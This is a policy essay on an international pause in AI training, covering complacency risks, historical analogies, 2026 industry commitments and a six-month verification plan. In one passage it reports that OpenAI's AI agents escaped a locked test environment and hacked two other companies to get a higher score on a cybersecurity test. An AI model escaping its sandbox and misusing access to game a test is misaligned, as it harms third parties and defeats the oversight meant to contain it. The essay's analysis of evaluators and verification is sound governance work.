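No government has yet held a general AI pause, so there is no direct evidence of what people would do after one. The indirect evidence is mixed.

### How success could weaken a later halt

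Six months without a disaster are weak evidence that AI is safe. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI would cause a visible disaster in 5% of six-month periods or in only 1%. After six months without one, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the 5% view only from 50% to 49%. Even that drop is too large if the pause itself prevented a disaster. But many people will lower their estimate of the danger by more than this, especially if supporters of the pause had predicted a catastrophe, and *s* will fall.

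**Leaders claim success.** The politicians who negotiate a pause will want credit for it, particularly before an election. They can campaign much more easily on having made AI safe than on a finding such as a tenth of the counted chips being missing. Voters who trust them may stop asking for further action, which also lowers *s*.

**People mistake clean inspections for safety.** Inspectors would check whether companies had stopped training, not whether AI is dangerous, and they would find only the breaches they could recognise. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that two of 100 data centres are cheating, and six monthly rounds of random visits find nothing. On the earlier assumptions about inspections, their estimate should fall to about 2% if inspectors always recognise a breach, or 6.5% if they miss half. If the cheating is small-scale research that inspectors cannot recognise,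 the estimate should stay at 20%. A government that overlooks these limits may see no need for a long halt (*s*) or for better inspections (*q*).

**A weak measure can satisfy the demand for a strong one.** A government under pressure to act on AI could agree to a pause that barely interrupts development, and the pressure might then ease. This would lower *s* even if nobody made false claims about what the pause had achieved.

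**Inspectors lose their staff and funds.** Once training resumes, finance ministries will ask why they are still paying for inspectors when there is no halt to check. The resulting cuts lower *q*, and they can do the most damage when combined with a loss of will. In the main example, a kept pause leaves *s* at 0.25 and *q* at 0.50, for a product of 0.125. If *s* then falls to 0.20 and budget cuts lower *q* to 0.30, the product returns to 0.06, its value without a pause.

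### Experiments on mild measures and lucky escapes

The clearest experimental evidence that a mild measure can reduce demand for a strong one comes from climate policy. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six survey experiments. The mild measure was a "nudge", under which electricity companies would enrol households in a renewable-energy plan unless they opted out. The strong measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton, which would cut emissions much more but also raise prices.

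In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online imagined they were policymakers. When the only choice was between the tax and nothing, 70% chose the tax. When the nudge was also available, and people could choose both, only 55% chose the tax. A repeat with 800 people found smaller falls of about eight percentage points, which chance could explain.

In another experiment, which emphasised what the tax would cost consumers, the green nudge cut support for the tax from 45% to 26%. A nudge about retirement saving made no difference, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. They seem to have felt that the green nudge had already dealt with some of the problem.

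Considering the nudge first also reduced experts' support for the tax. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked on public policy, 76% supported the tax if they considered it first and 59% if they considered the nudge first. In a similar experiment with the general public, the figures were 61% and 43%. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

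The final experiment tested two ways to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. Among people who considered the nudge first, support was 72% when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve, and 73% when they pointed out that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes. Neither explanation made the nudge noticeably less popular.

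People made these hypothetical choices within a few minutes. A nudge is also more like an AI pause that costs companies almost nothing, such as a brief delay in releasing models they have already trained, than one that stops valuable work. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 might have a similar effect on demand for a pause.

Luck can also make people feel safer than they should. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define a near-miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. They argue that managers tend to count near-misses as successes and so feel safer. They distinguish this feeling from the risk managers would calculate from statistics. In one of their experiments, participants saw data on past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near-misses.

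An AI pause could easily produce near-misses. Suppose that inspectors discover and stop a secret training run only because an engineer happens to mention it. Officials may announce that the inspections work, even though the inspectors could miss the next run if nobody mentions it.

### American concern after the 1963 test ban

The 1963 treaty that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones is probably the best-known case of a partial success followed by a loss of interest. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how completely the American campaign against nuclear weapons faded. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16% did, and the subject soon disappeared from the list of urgent problems. The Student Peace Union drew hundreds of delegates to its conventions in the early 1960s, but only 25 came in spring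 1964, and it disbanded.

In late 1959, 77% of Americans had wanted the nuclear test moratorium then in force to continue. The widespread concern about AI in today's polls is therefore a poor guide to how much would remain after a pause.

Testing continued underground. Boyer reports that the United States tested more often in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, and that some of the weapons were fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The comparison is a little unfair, because the earlier period included the moratorium of almost three years. Even so, the treaty had plainly not stopped the arms race, though many campaigners had hoped it would start to.

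Boyer offers five main explanations for the decline. The treaty and those that followed gave an appearance of progress. Once tests moved underground and fallout was no longer in the news, the weapons seemed remote. Officials promoted a bright future for civilian nuclear power. The theory of deterrence reassured people that neither side would dare to attack, and its technicality made it hard for outsiders to argue with. Finally, the Vietnam War absorbed the public's attention and activists' energy. In a 1969 poll, 63% of Americans listed Vietnam among the country's two or three most important problems, while 2% listed the danger of nuclear war.

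The treaty helped create the appearance of progress and make fallout disappear, so both fit the complacency objection. Some activists also found the treaty reassuring. Students for a Democratic Society, which became the decade's leading radical student group, cited it in a 1963 manifesto as a sign that the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid nuclear war. The group therefore made other kinds of American intervention abroad its main foreign-policy concern.

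But Vietnam, nuclear power and deterrence theory could have drawn attention away from disarmament even without a treaty. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some campaigners were exhausted after a decade of protest, and that the treaty and improving relations between Washington and Moscow convinced many people that the nuclear crisis was over. That belief had some basis, since the two governments seemed less likely to use their nuclear weapons after 1963, though they still had them.

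The timing suggests that Vietnam did not start the decline, although it probably prolonged it. The editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* remarked on the public's changed mood in January 1964, more than a year before the major American escalation in Vietnam. He attributed the change to the treaty, the end of the Cuban crisis and better relations with the Soviet Union. The poll figures are six years apart, and nothing shows how much of the fall came after the treaty, so they cannot separate these causes.

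Governments did keep negotiating, agreeing a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and, between the two superpowers, some limits on missiles in 1972. So *s*, which is about governments, probably fell less than public concern did. But governments did not agree to ban underground tests until the 1990s, and mass protest against nuclear weapons did not return until the early 1980s. If public concern about AI took that long to recover, the chip registry from the first pause would be nearly useless by then.

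### Stockholm's congestion charge

Support for congestion charging in Stockholm rose after a temporary trial. From 3 January to 31 July 2006, the city charged most drivers one or two euros each time they drove into or out of the inner city on a weekday. The charge had been very unpopular beforehand, partly because the mayor had promised not to introduce it. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that support was 43% in spring 2004 and 34% just before the trial, then rose to 53% once the charge was in force. That September, 53% of valid votes in a referendum favoured keeping it. The charge became permanent in August 2007, and support reached 65% that December and 72% in late 2013.

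Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%, and people could see that the queues were shorter. Eliasson thinks support rose partly because the benefits were larger and the drawbacks smaller than people had expected. Familiarity also helped, as did a general tendency to prefer the status quo. Even among the drivers who paid most often, support eventually rose from a low of 15% to 53%.

Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging* reports that Edinburgh, unlike Stockholm, held its vote before introducing a charge, and a clear majority rejected the charge. A survey of Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon found that only experience of a charge could explain why charging was so much more popular in Stockholm.

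Stockholm's congestion charge also increased over time. By early 2014, the parties that had once opposed it had agreed to raise it substantially and extend it to a bypass. They had come to like the revenue, which helped pay for roads and would help pay for a metro extension. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that public support later fell slightly, after the city revised the system.

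A modest first step can lead to a stronger one when it creates a group that would gain from the second. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-damaging chemicals, is a well-known example. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals. By 1992, with manufacturers developing substitutes to sell, governments had agreed that rich countries would stop producing the original chemicals by 1996.

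An AI pause would share some of Stockholm's advantages. People who expected it to wreck the economy might find that their AI services still worked and the cost was bearable. That would support Grace's view that a first pause makes another more likely by showing that pausing is possible.

The benefits of an AI pause would be much harder to see than the emptier roads during Stockholm's congestion charge trial, because nobody notices a disaster that did not happen. TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide* recounts that traffic "almost rebounded" to its old level when the trial stopped, which showed residents the charge's effect a second time. When an AI pause ended, the most visible result would probably be a series of better models, which many people would welcome. Stockholm's voters also only had to bring back a charge they had already tried, whereas a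 long halt would be much more demanding than the pause before it. The trial is therefore better evidence that people would come to tolerate a short pause than that they would then want a long one.

### How much will a pause could afford to lose

The table starts with an *s* of 0.30 and changes it in the same proportion as opinion changed in each case. Without a pause, *s* × *q* is 0.06. With a pause and a *q* of 0.50, as in the main example, *s* can fall by 60% before the product drops to 0.06. If *q* is only 0.30, *s* can fall by a third.

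| Change in opinion | *s* afterwards | *s* × *q* if *q* is 0.50 | *s* × *q* if *q* is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, when people considered the nudge first (61% to 43%) | 0.21 | 0.105 | 0.063 |
| Carbon tax with its costs emphasised (45% to 26%) | 0.17 | 0.087 | 0.052 |
| American concern about war, 1959 to 1965 (64% to 16%) | 0.075 | 0.038 | 0.023 |
| Stockholm's charge, 2004 to the 2006 trial (43% to 53%) | 0.37 | 0.185 | 0.111 |

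These figures are a rough guide, since support in a survey doesn't measure the chance that a government will act. The treaty was also only one of several causes of the decline in the 1960s row. But if political will did collapse on that scale, even a pause that built a lot of capacity would have done harm. Smaller losses like those in the experiments matter mainly when the pause builds little capacity.

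A pause that requires little of companies is worrying because it is the most like a nudge and the least likely to produce serious inspections. A demanding pause would be harder to agree on, but it would build more capacity for verification and enforcement in return for any political will it used up.

### Karnofsky's worry about a partial pause

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky raised a related problem, that campaigning for a pause on AI might lead to only a "partial pause". Karnofsky, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause work on more capable general AI, including the production of the most useful chips. But the risk of a partial pause left him unsure whether to campaign for this.

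He imagined that some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. A ban might cover large training runs but leave companies free to improve existing models, find better algorithms and build more chips. Once it ended, perhaps because people felt its supporters had "cried wolf", AI could advance much faster than it would have without a ban. Badly written rules might also rely on companies to comply voluntarily, so that reckless companies raced ahead after cautious ones dropped out.

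Karnofsky thought an American law against training beyond the level of the best models at the time would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, if it had broad public support and was meant to last until there was a convincing way to limit the risks. He thought a pause would be bad if it rested on executive orders that the next president would probably overturn, had patchy enforcement and did nothing about chips or algorithms. He held both views with little confidence. Unlike the law he described, a short pause has a fixed end date, so its supporters would have to show that the capacity it left behind for verifying and enforcing a longer halt made up for that.

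Some of this has changed since 2023. A ban on large training runs alone would now miss even more of what matters, because post-training and AI-run research have grown. Karnofsky has also joined Anthropic, where he led the latest revision of its "responsible scaling policy", a voluntary framework under which more capable models get stronger safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) announced the new version in February and said it was meant to keep what had worked and add transparency and accountability.

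Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) defends the move away from binding commitments. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic slowed down alone, people would mostly see it as crying wolf, because a company can be in a "grey zone" where it can no longer make a good case that the risks are low but cannot convince others that they are high. Anthropic entered this zone in May 2025, when it introduced stronger protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

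An international pause would avoid one company slowing down while its rivals continue, but it might well begin and end inside the grey zone. Its supporters could not then prove that it had been needed, and many people would see a quiet six months as a false alarm.

Karnofsky also considered in 2023 whether governments might treat companies' voluntary policies as sufficient and give up on regulation. He expected them to treat the policies as a minimum if there was strong political support for tougher rules. Without that support, he thought it would still be a major benefit if the industry's own standards included conditional pauses. GovAI reports that such policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so a modest measure did lead to stronger ones. Demands for documents and safeguards have grown, but none of those laws provides for a general pause,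 and Anthropic has meanwhile weakened its own commitment to halt development.

### Guarding against complacency

Governments could say from the start that the pause is a first step. In the carbon-tax experiment, a short explanation of the nudge's limits restored support for the tax, which is encouraging. An honest announcement might explain that the pause will not make existing models safe or show whether future ones are dangerous.

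However, the people in that experiment chose immediately after reading the explanation, whereas voters would have to remember it for six months while politicians took credit for the pause. The inspectors should therefore repeat the explanation in a public report when the pause ends, since they have less to gain than politicians from calling the pause a success. Calling the pause a first step will also make companies that fear an endless halt more reluctant to accept it. Governments could reduce that fear by promising only a new decision based on the evidence, not a second pause.

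A second remedy is to publish a report on what inspectors failed to check during the pause. It could give the number of sites they never visited, the share of chip time they could not account for and the kinds of research they could not detect. It should also list the breaches they found by luck, and count them as failures of the inspection system. Stockholm's evaluation of its trial is a useful model. It produced almost 30 reports on matters from traffic to emissions.

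Publishing these gaps could help cheats, particularly if the report named the sites or described how to defeat a sensor. The inspectors could publish national totals and give the details only to the governments involved. Some leaders will resist publishing even the totals, because the figures would be embarrassing. They would be more likely to accept a duty to publish if it were agreed before the pause begins, when nobody knows how bad the results will be.

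Finally, legislatures could secure the inspectors' budgets for several years beyond the end of the pause, perhaps through an annual fee on registered chips. A fee of $10 per H100-equivalent, a tiny fraction of the chip's price, would raise $100 million a year from a stock of 10 million. The network that monitors nuclear tests has kept growing for decades even though its treaty is still not in force, so a permanent organisation with steady funding can survive long periods of political neglect.

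Secure funding also has drawbacks. Inspectors with little to inspect may lose their skills, and an agency that depends on public worry about AI has a reason to exaggerate the danger. More importantly, the money protects *q* and does little directly for *s*. The inspectors could still help *s* a little by publishing a new chip count every year. In the 1950s, reports of radioactive strontium in wheat and milk kept Americans aware that nuclear testing was continuing.

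## Building the same capacity without a pause

Governments can count chips, train inspectors and pass laws while AI development continues. If they would do all this anyway, we should credit a pause only with what it adds. The second half of 2026 partly tests this objection, because AI companies and the US government took several steps towards verification without a general pause.

### From the July letter to the White House accord

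On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

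A week later, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a precaution in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this helped the letter attract so many names, since people could sign without agreeing that the time to act had come. By the evening of publication it had 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its AI lab DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic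 also endorsed it as companies. The letter created no capacity itself, but it takes the approach favored in the objection, building the machinery first and deciding later whether to use it.

Amodei's first essay followed on 12 September. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and committed Anthropic to admitting them without waiting for its rivals.

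Other company heads responded within hours. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and that Altman agreed and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026), Altman saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety.

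Critics distrusted the people calling for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that the White House adviser David Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley suspected that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies would preserve those companies' lead. An industry-wide pause would face the same suspicion, so its supporters also need inspectors whom the companies have not chosen.

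The US government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. It describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and a separate internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of this. Mascellino notes that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

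Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company that ignores it has little to fear beyond bad publicity. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Basu reports that Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord may make outside audits normal, and it leaves room for later laws. But the auditors would check whether a company's safety controls work, not whether it has stopped training. None of the four layers involves a chip count, a limit on development or any role for another country.

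### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators are the most useful capacity anyone built in these months. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace.

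METR's staff started work at Anthropic before Amodei's first essay. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

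This was a small operation. Teams of the same size at the five best-supplied frontier developers would total only 12 or 13 full-time people. Checking a pause would take more people, because they would have to watch continuously and a company hiding a breach would cooperate less. Still, METR gained experience with training records and internal AI use, which inspectors would need to understand in a pause that covered AI-run research.

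According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

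METR could still publish its main conclusions, including one that was awkward for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Besides METR, Anthropic is working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. In October it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

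Olson reports that sceptics doubt these evaluators are independent enough, pointing to financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Olson also reports that many safety organisations employ former staff of the companies they study. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models for the work.

Redactions are a bigger problem for verification between countries. An American regulator could probably obtain the redacted evidence by law, but a Chinese official would have to trust an American non-profit's conclusions without seeing the evidence that best supported them. The official could hardly ask for that evidence, because it was redacted to keep it from competitors. Embedded evaluators therefore help much more with domestic verification than with verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

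### Speed limits instead of a pause

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, moved from access to rules. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the five principles that Amodei wants Congress to write into law for companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally.
- **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed testers could block a release, or block training inside a company.
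- **Embedded evaluators.** Frontier companies would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly better model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
- **Pacing.** Companies could not train or deploy more capable models without matching gains in safety and security.

Such a law is still only a proposal, but if Congress passed it, it would supply a large part of the missing enforcement capacity in the United States. Officials would have the power to stop a training run, and they might have used it several times before anyone proposed a long halt. Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had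 complied with the new rules.

Anthropic has meanwhile adopted some measures on its own, which Amodei calls experiments. It will observe the 14-day wait described earlier, during which a new model may still do safety and security research. It has also postponed pre-training of its next model from November until at least January, and is holding back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

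Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that AI will escape human control after six more generations of models, and calculates that the waits would delay this by 6 × 14 = 84 days. The same calculation for the proposed legal wait gives 360 to 540 days. Häggström complains that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless his competitors must too.

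The short wait seems more useful as practice for verification than as protection. For two weeks, evaluators have a real promise to check. They can search the logs for signs that the new model worked on its successor, and they have to distinguish that work from permitted safety research. They could also confirm that the postponed training run had not started. These measures are very small pauses, each covering one activity at one company. They support the objection more than anything else Amodei proposes, because they let a company rehearse much of the inspection without the whole industry stopping.

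However, evaluators can check a speed limit only from inside the company. A power meter may show that chips are training a model, but not which AI system designed the experiment. A law like Amodei's would therefore give inspectors plenty of practice reading logs, but very little with the meters and chip counts that rival governments might accept more easily.

Amodei recognises that agreements with China would be harder. In his first essay, ABC News reports, he thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible, followed by joint standards for testing models before release, and then a speed limit on self-improving AI. Despite the new incident hotline, neither the United States nor China placed inspectors in the other's data centres between July and December.

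### Starting with domestic pacing

*How to pace the US frontier*, written by the AI Futures Project about a week after the July letter, considers how the United States could begin with its own companies. It argues that the government could make them slow down almost immediately, though preparation would make this cheaper and more effective, and it describes four tentative options.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. They could still stockpile AI-generated data for later, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

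Another option would allow AI development to continue slowly. It could require companies to devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research, and to publish the code and results of that research with few exceptions. Auditors then wouldn't have to judge what counts as safety research, because a company that used this compute to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors.

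The remaining 5% would still allow a large training run. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and 5% of that is 85,000. On the assumptions used for the chip count, these could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, roughly half of what it took to train Grok 4. Auditors would also have to be precise, since an error of five percentage points would double the compute available for making models more capable.

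Instead of dividing up compute, the government could restrict which models do AI research. The group suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This wait is similar to Anthropic's 14-day one but about twenty times as long. In the group's modelling, the restriction slows progress most at high levels of capability, when the group thinks extra time is most valuable.

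The most ambitious option is for the government to limit each company's estimated chance of causing an existential catastrophe to, for example, 1% a month, with outside assessors making the estimates. Three companies that each ran at this limit for 17 months would together create a risk of about 40%, which the group concedes is enormous by aviation standards. It considers a risk limit the best system if the assessors do their work well. But the estimates would depend on personal judgement, so companies could lobby the assessors, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

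All four options would train auditors and show which rules companies can evade. They would do less to prepare for an international halt. The group expects that rival governments would demand more access than a domestic regulator needs, sturdier equipment such as network taps, and a way to deal with unmonitored chips. Without that preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while. Domestic pacing could also last only about a year, the time the group thinks China would need to catch up if the United States halted.

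The AI Futures Project also considers setting up the checks without enforcing any rule, as the objection proposes. It prefers to try out real rules, starting with a requirement to use 5% to 20% of compute for published safety research, because this is better preparation and may be useful in itself. Its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing would be worthwhile yet, but all favour starting a moderate trial now.

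### Comparing the two routes

In the simple model, a kept pause gives an *s* of 0.25 and a *q* of 0.50, for a product of 0.125. The original comparison assumed that without a pause *q* would stay at 0.20. Suppose instead that governments build verification and enforcement while development continues, and that this raises *q* to 0.40. They have had no apparent success to make them complacent, so *s* stays at 0.30. The product is

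0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12,

which almost equals the result of a pause that is certain to hold. If the pause has only an 80% chance of holding, and a broken one leaves the product at 0.02 as before, its expected value is

0.80 × 0.125 + 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.104.

In that case, building the capacity without a pause is the better choice, and it also avoids the months without better AI. A pause would be better only if the parties were more than 95% sure of keeping it. The next table shows how much this threshold depends on what would happen without a pause.

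| Without a pause | *s* | *q* | *s* × *q* | *r* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments build nothing | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| They build a little | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| They build a lot | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| They build a lot but grow complacent | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| They build almost as much as in a pause | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Pausing never wins |

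The fourth row matters because building without a pause can breed complacency too, as the White House accord might.

The figure of 0.40 also assumes that governments do the work. If they might not, the value without a pause is between 0.06 and 0.12. A pause with an 80% chance of holding is worth 0.104, which is more than relying on governments to build the capacity anyway if the chance that they would do so is below about 73%. Much of the disagreement about pausing is over this probability.

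### What a pause would still add

Supporters of a pause have reasons to think this capacity is unlikely to be built without one. The main reason is the argument behind the third premise, that governments can put off a chip registry until a pause gives them something to lose by waiting. Even during a pause, negotiators often miss their deadlines, as the earlier moratoriums show.

The events of 2026 count partly against this reply. METR was inside Anthropic within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, without a pause. But Anthropic invited an evaluator it already knew and kept the right to redact the findings. A government has far less reason to admit inspectors from a rival state when it has made no promise for them to check. Iran, for instance, accepted daily inspections when it promised to freeze part of its nuclear work.

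Inspectors also need practice. Staged breaches and 14-day waits provide some, but a company that volunteers for a test has little reason to cheat. A pause on valuable work would show how companies behave when they would rather not comply.

Continued AI development helps engineers build some tools. They can learn to recognise the power signature of a large training run only while companies are training models, just as seismologists needed explosions to study.

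| Part of the capacity | What governments can do without a pause | What a pause adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Build most of it from sales records and declarations | A stronger reason to find undeclared sites |
| Inspectors and evaluators | Train them inside willing companies | Experience with unwilling ones |
| Power meters | Test them on real training runs | A check that the signal stops when training does |
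| Legal powers | Pass them, and use them to enforce speed limits | Orders to stop valuable work |
| Access to a rival's sites | Negotiate it, though neither Washington nor Beijing has offered it | A promise that both sides want to verify |
| A record of kept promises | Keep small promises, such as using a hotline | A costly promise that others can check |

Only the work in the last two rows clearly depends on a pause or another restriction as burdensome to both sides. A long international halt would also need that work most. The rest can begin now, which suggests doing it first and using a pause to test it.

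Suppose that governments have already raised *q* to 0.40, and that a kept pause would then raise it to 0.60 by opening sites in both countries, while *s* falls to 0.25. The product is 0.15. If the pause breaks, *s* falls to 0.10 and *q* stays at 0.40, for a product of 0.04. With an 80% chance of holding, the pause is worth

0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.128,

slightly more than the 0.12 from leaving it out. The pause now needs only a 73% chance of holding, and working inspections should make it more likely to hold. But if Washington and Beijing still refused each other's inspectors, so that the pause raised *q* only to 0.50, it would need a 94% chance.

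## A timetable and terms for a short pause

Even governments that had prepared well would have to decide how much work to attempt during a pause. Some parts of verification take weeks and others take years, so the length of the pause determines which parts governments can test.

### How long each part takes

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long governments would need to design and deploy dozens of verification methods. They estimate that setting up a chip registry or physically counting the chips at declared sites would take less than a year. Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre would take up to two years. Using chips' reply times to check their locations would take two to four years, partly because existing chips may not protect their secret keys well enough. Developing entirely new chips with better security would take at least two years, and replacing much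 of the existing stock would then take more than a year.

These figures are optimistic. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them and assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Estimates of how long it takes to train inspectors are hard to find. METR's staff took eleven weeks to reach their conclusions about Anthropic, but they already knew how frontier companies work. A small group of inspectors could be enough. If a team of five spends a week at each site, 20 visits a month would occupy about five teams, or 25 people. Finding 25 people whom both the United States and China will admit could take longer than training them.

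Opinions differ most about legislation. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make its companies slow down today with very little setup, while the blog reader mentioned earlier expected an enforceable rule to take four to six years. The estimates differ mostly because the first relies on existing powers and the second on creating a new agency.

The last three columns of the table are rough judgements based on these lead times.

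| Part | Estimated lead time | Needed before the pause | Unfinished after 3 months | Unfinished after 6 months | Unfinished after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 120 days in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Forms, a common unit and a baseline date | Smaller owners | The smallest owners | The smallest owners |
| First chip count | Under a year | Sales records and rights of entry | Most sites | Smaller sites | Hidden sites |
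| Trained inspectors | No firm estimate | A vetted core team | Most recruitment | Staff for frequent visits everywhere | Little |
| Monitoring equipment | Cameras at once, joint control of entrances within two years | Meters tested on real training runs | Most installation | Control of entrances | Control of entrances at some sites |
| Location checks by software | Two to four years | Years of development | Nearly everything | Nearly everything | Most of it |
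| New chip designs | At least two years, then over a year to spread | Years of development | Everything | Everything | Nearly everything |
| Legislation | Days under existing powers, perhaps years for a new agency | Power to order a shutdown | Almost any new law | Most new laws | Detailed rules |

Extending a pause from six months to twelve would improve the chip count and the inspectorate but would not deliver secure chips. A short pause therefore has to rely on people, records and simple equipment. According to AI Frontiers, inspectors inside AI companies could sustain a slowdown for many years while engineers develop better tools. If so, a slowdown could begin before those tools are ready. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up their development with investment, pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to defeat them, all of which can begin before a pause.

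### A six-month plan

As an illustration, suppose the United States and China agree to stop large training runs for six months and have 100 large sites between them. The pause starts eight weeks after they sign, about the same gap as in Iran's interim deal. During those weeks, companies wind down their training runs and inspectors install the first power meters.

In the first month, owners declare every site above 10 megawatts, the size at which satellites can reliably detect an undeclared site. One month is a quarter of the time the draft agreement allows for declarations, and it is realistic only because a few companies own most of the chips and smaller owners can declare later.

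Trial inspections run through the second and third months. Inspectors visit 20 randomly chosen sites each month, with a day's notice in the second month and none in the third. The two rounds should reach about 36 different sites, since some will be chosen twice. Inspectors count chips, check serial numbers, read the meters and record every room they cannot enter.

In the fourth month, cooperative operators run forbidden jobs at ten of the 20 sites due for a visit. The inspectors know that some sites are cheating, but not which ones or how many. The earlier calculations assumed that inspectors would recognise a breach once they were on site, and the exercise tests that assumption. In one of the ten cases, officials follow the full procedure up to a shutdown order. If the inspectors miss that case, the organisers reveal it so that the officials can still practise.

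The parties spend the fifth month correcting faults and repeating the failed tests. A month is enough to replace a bad meter or rewrite a confusing form, but not to pass a needed law. For each fault that will take longer to correct, the parties agree on a deadline and name an official responsible.

Independent assessors publish their findings halfway through the sixth month, leaving the governments two weeks to decide whether to renew the pause. If the work falls behind, the parties should drop some of it rather than move the end date. They could skip one round of trial visits, for example, but should keep the staged breach because nothing else in the plan tests how they respond to one.

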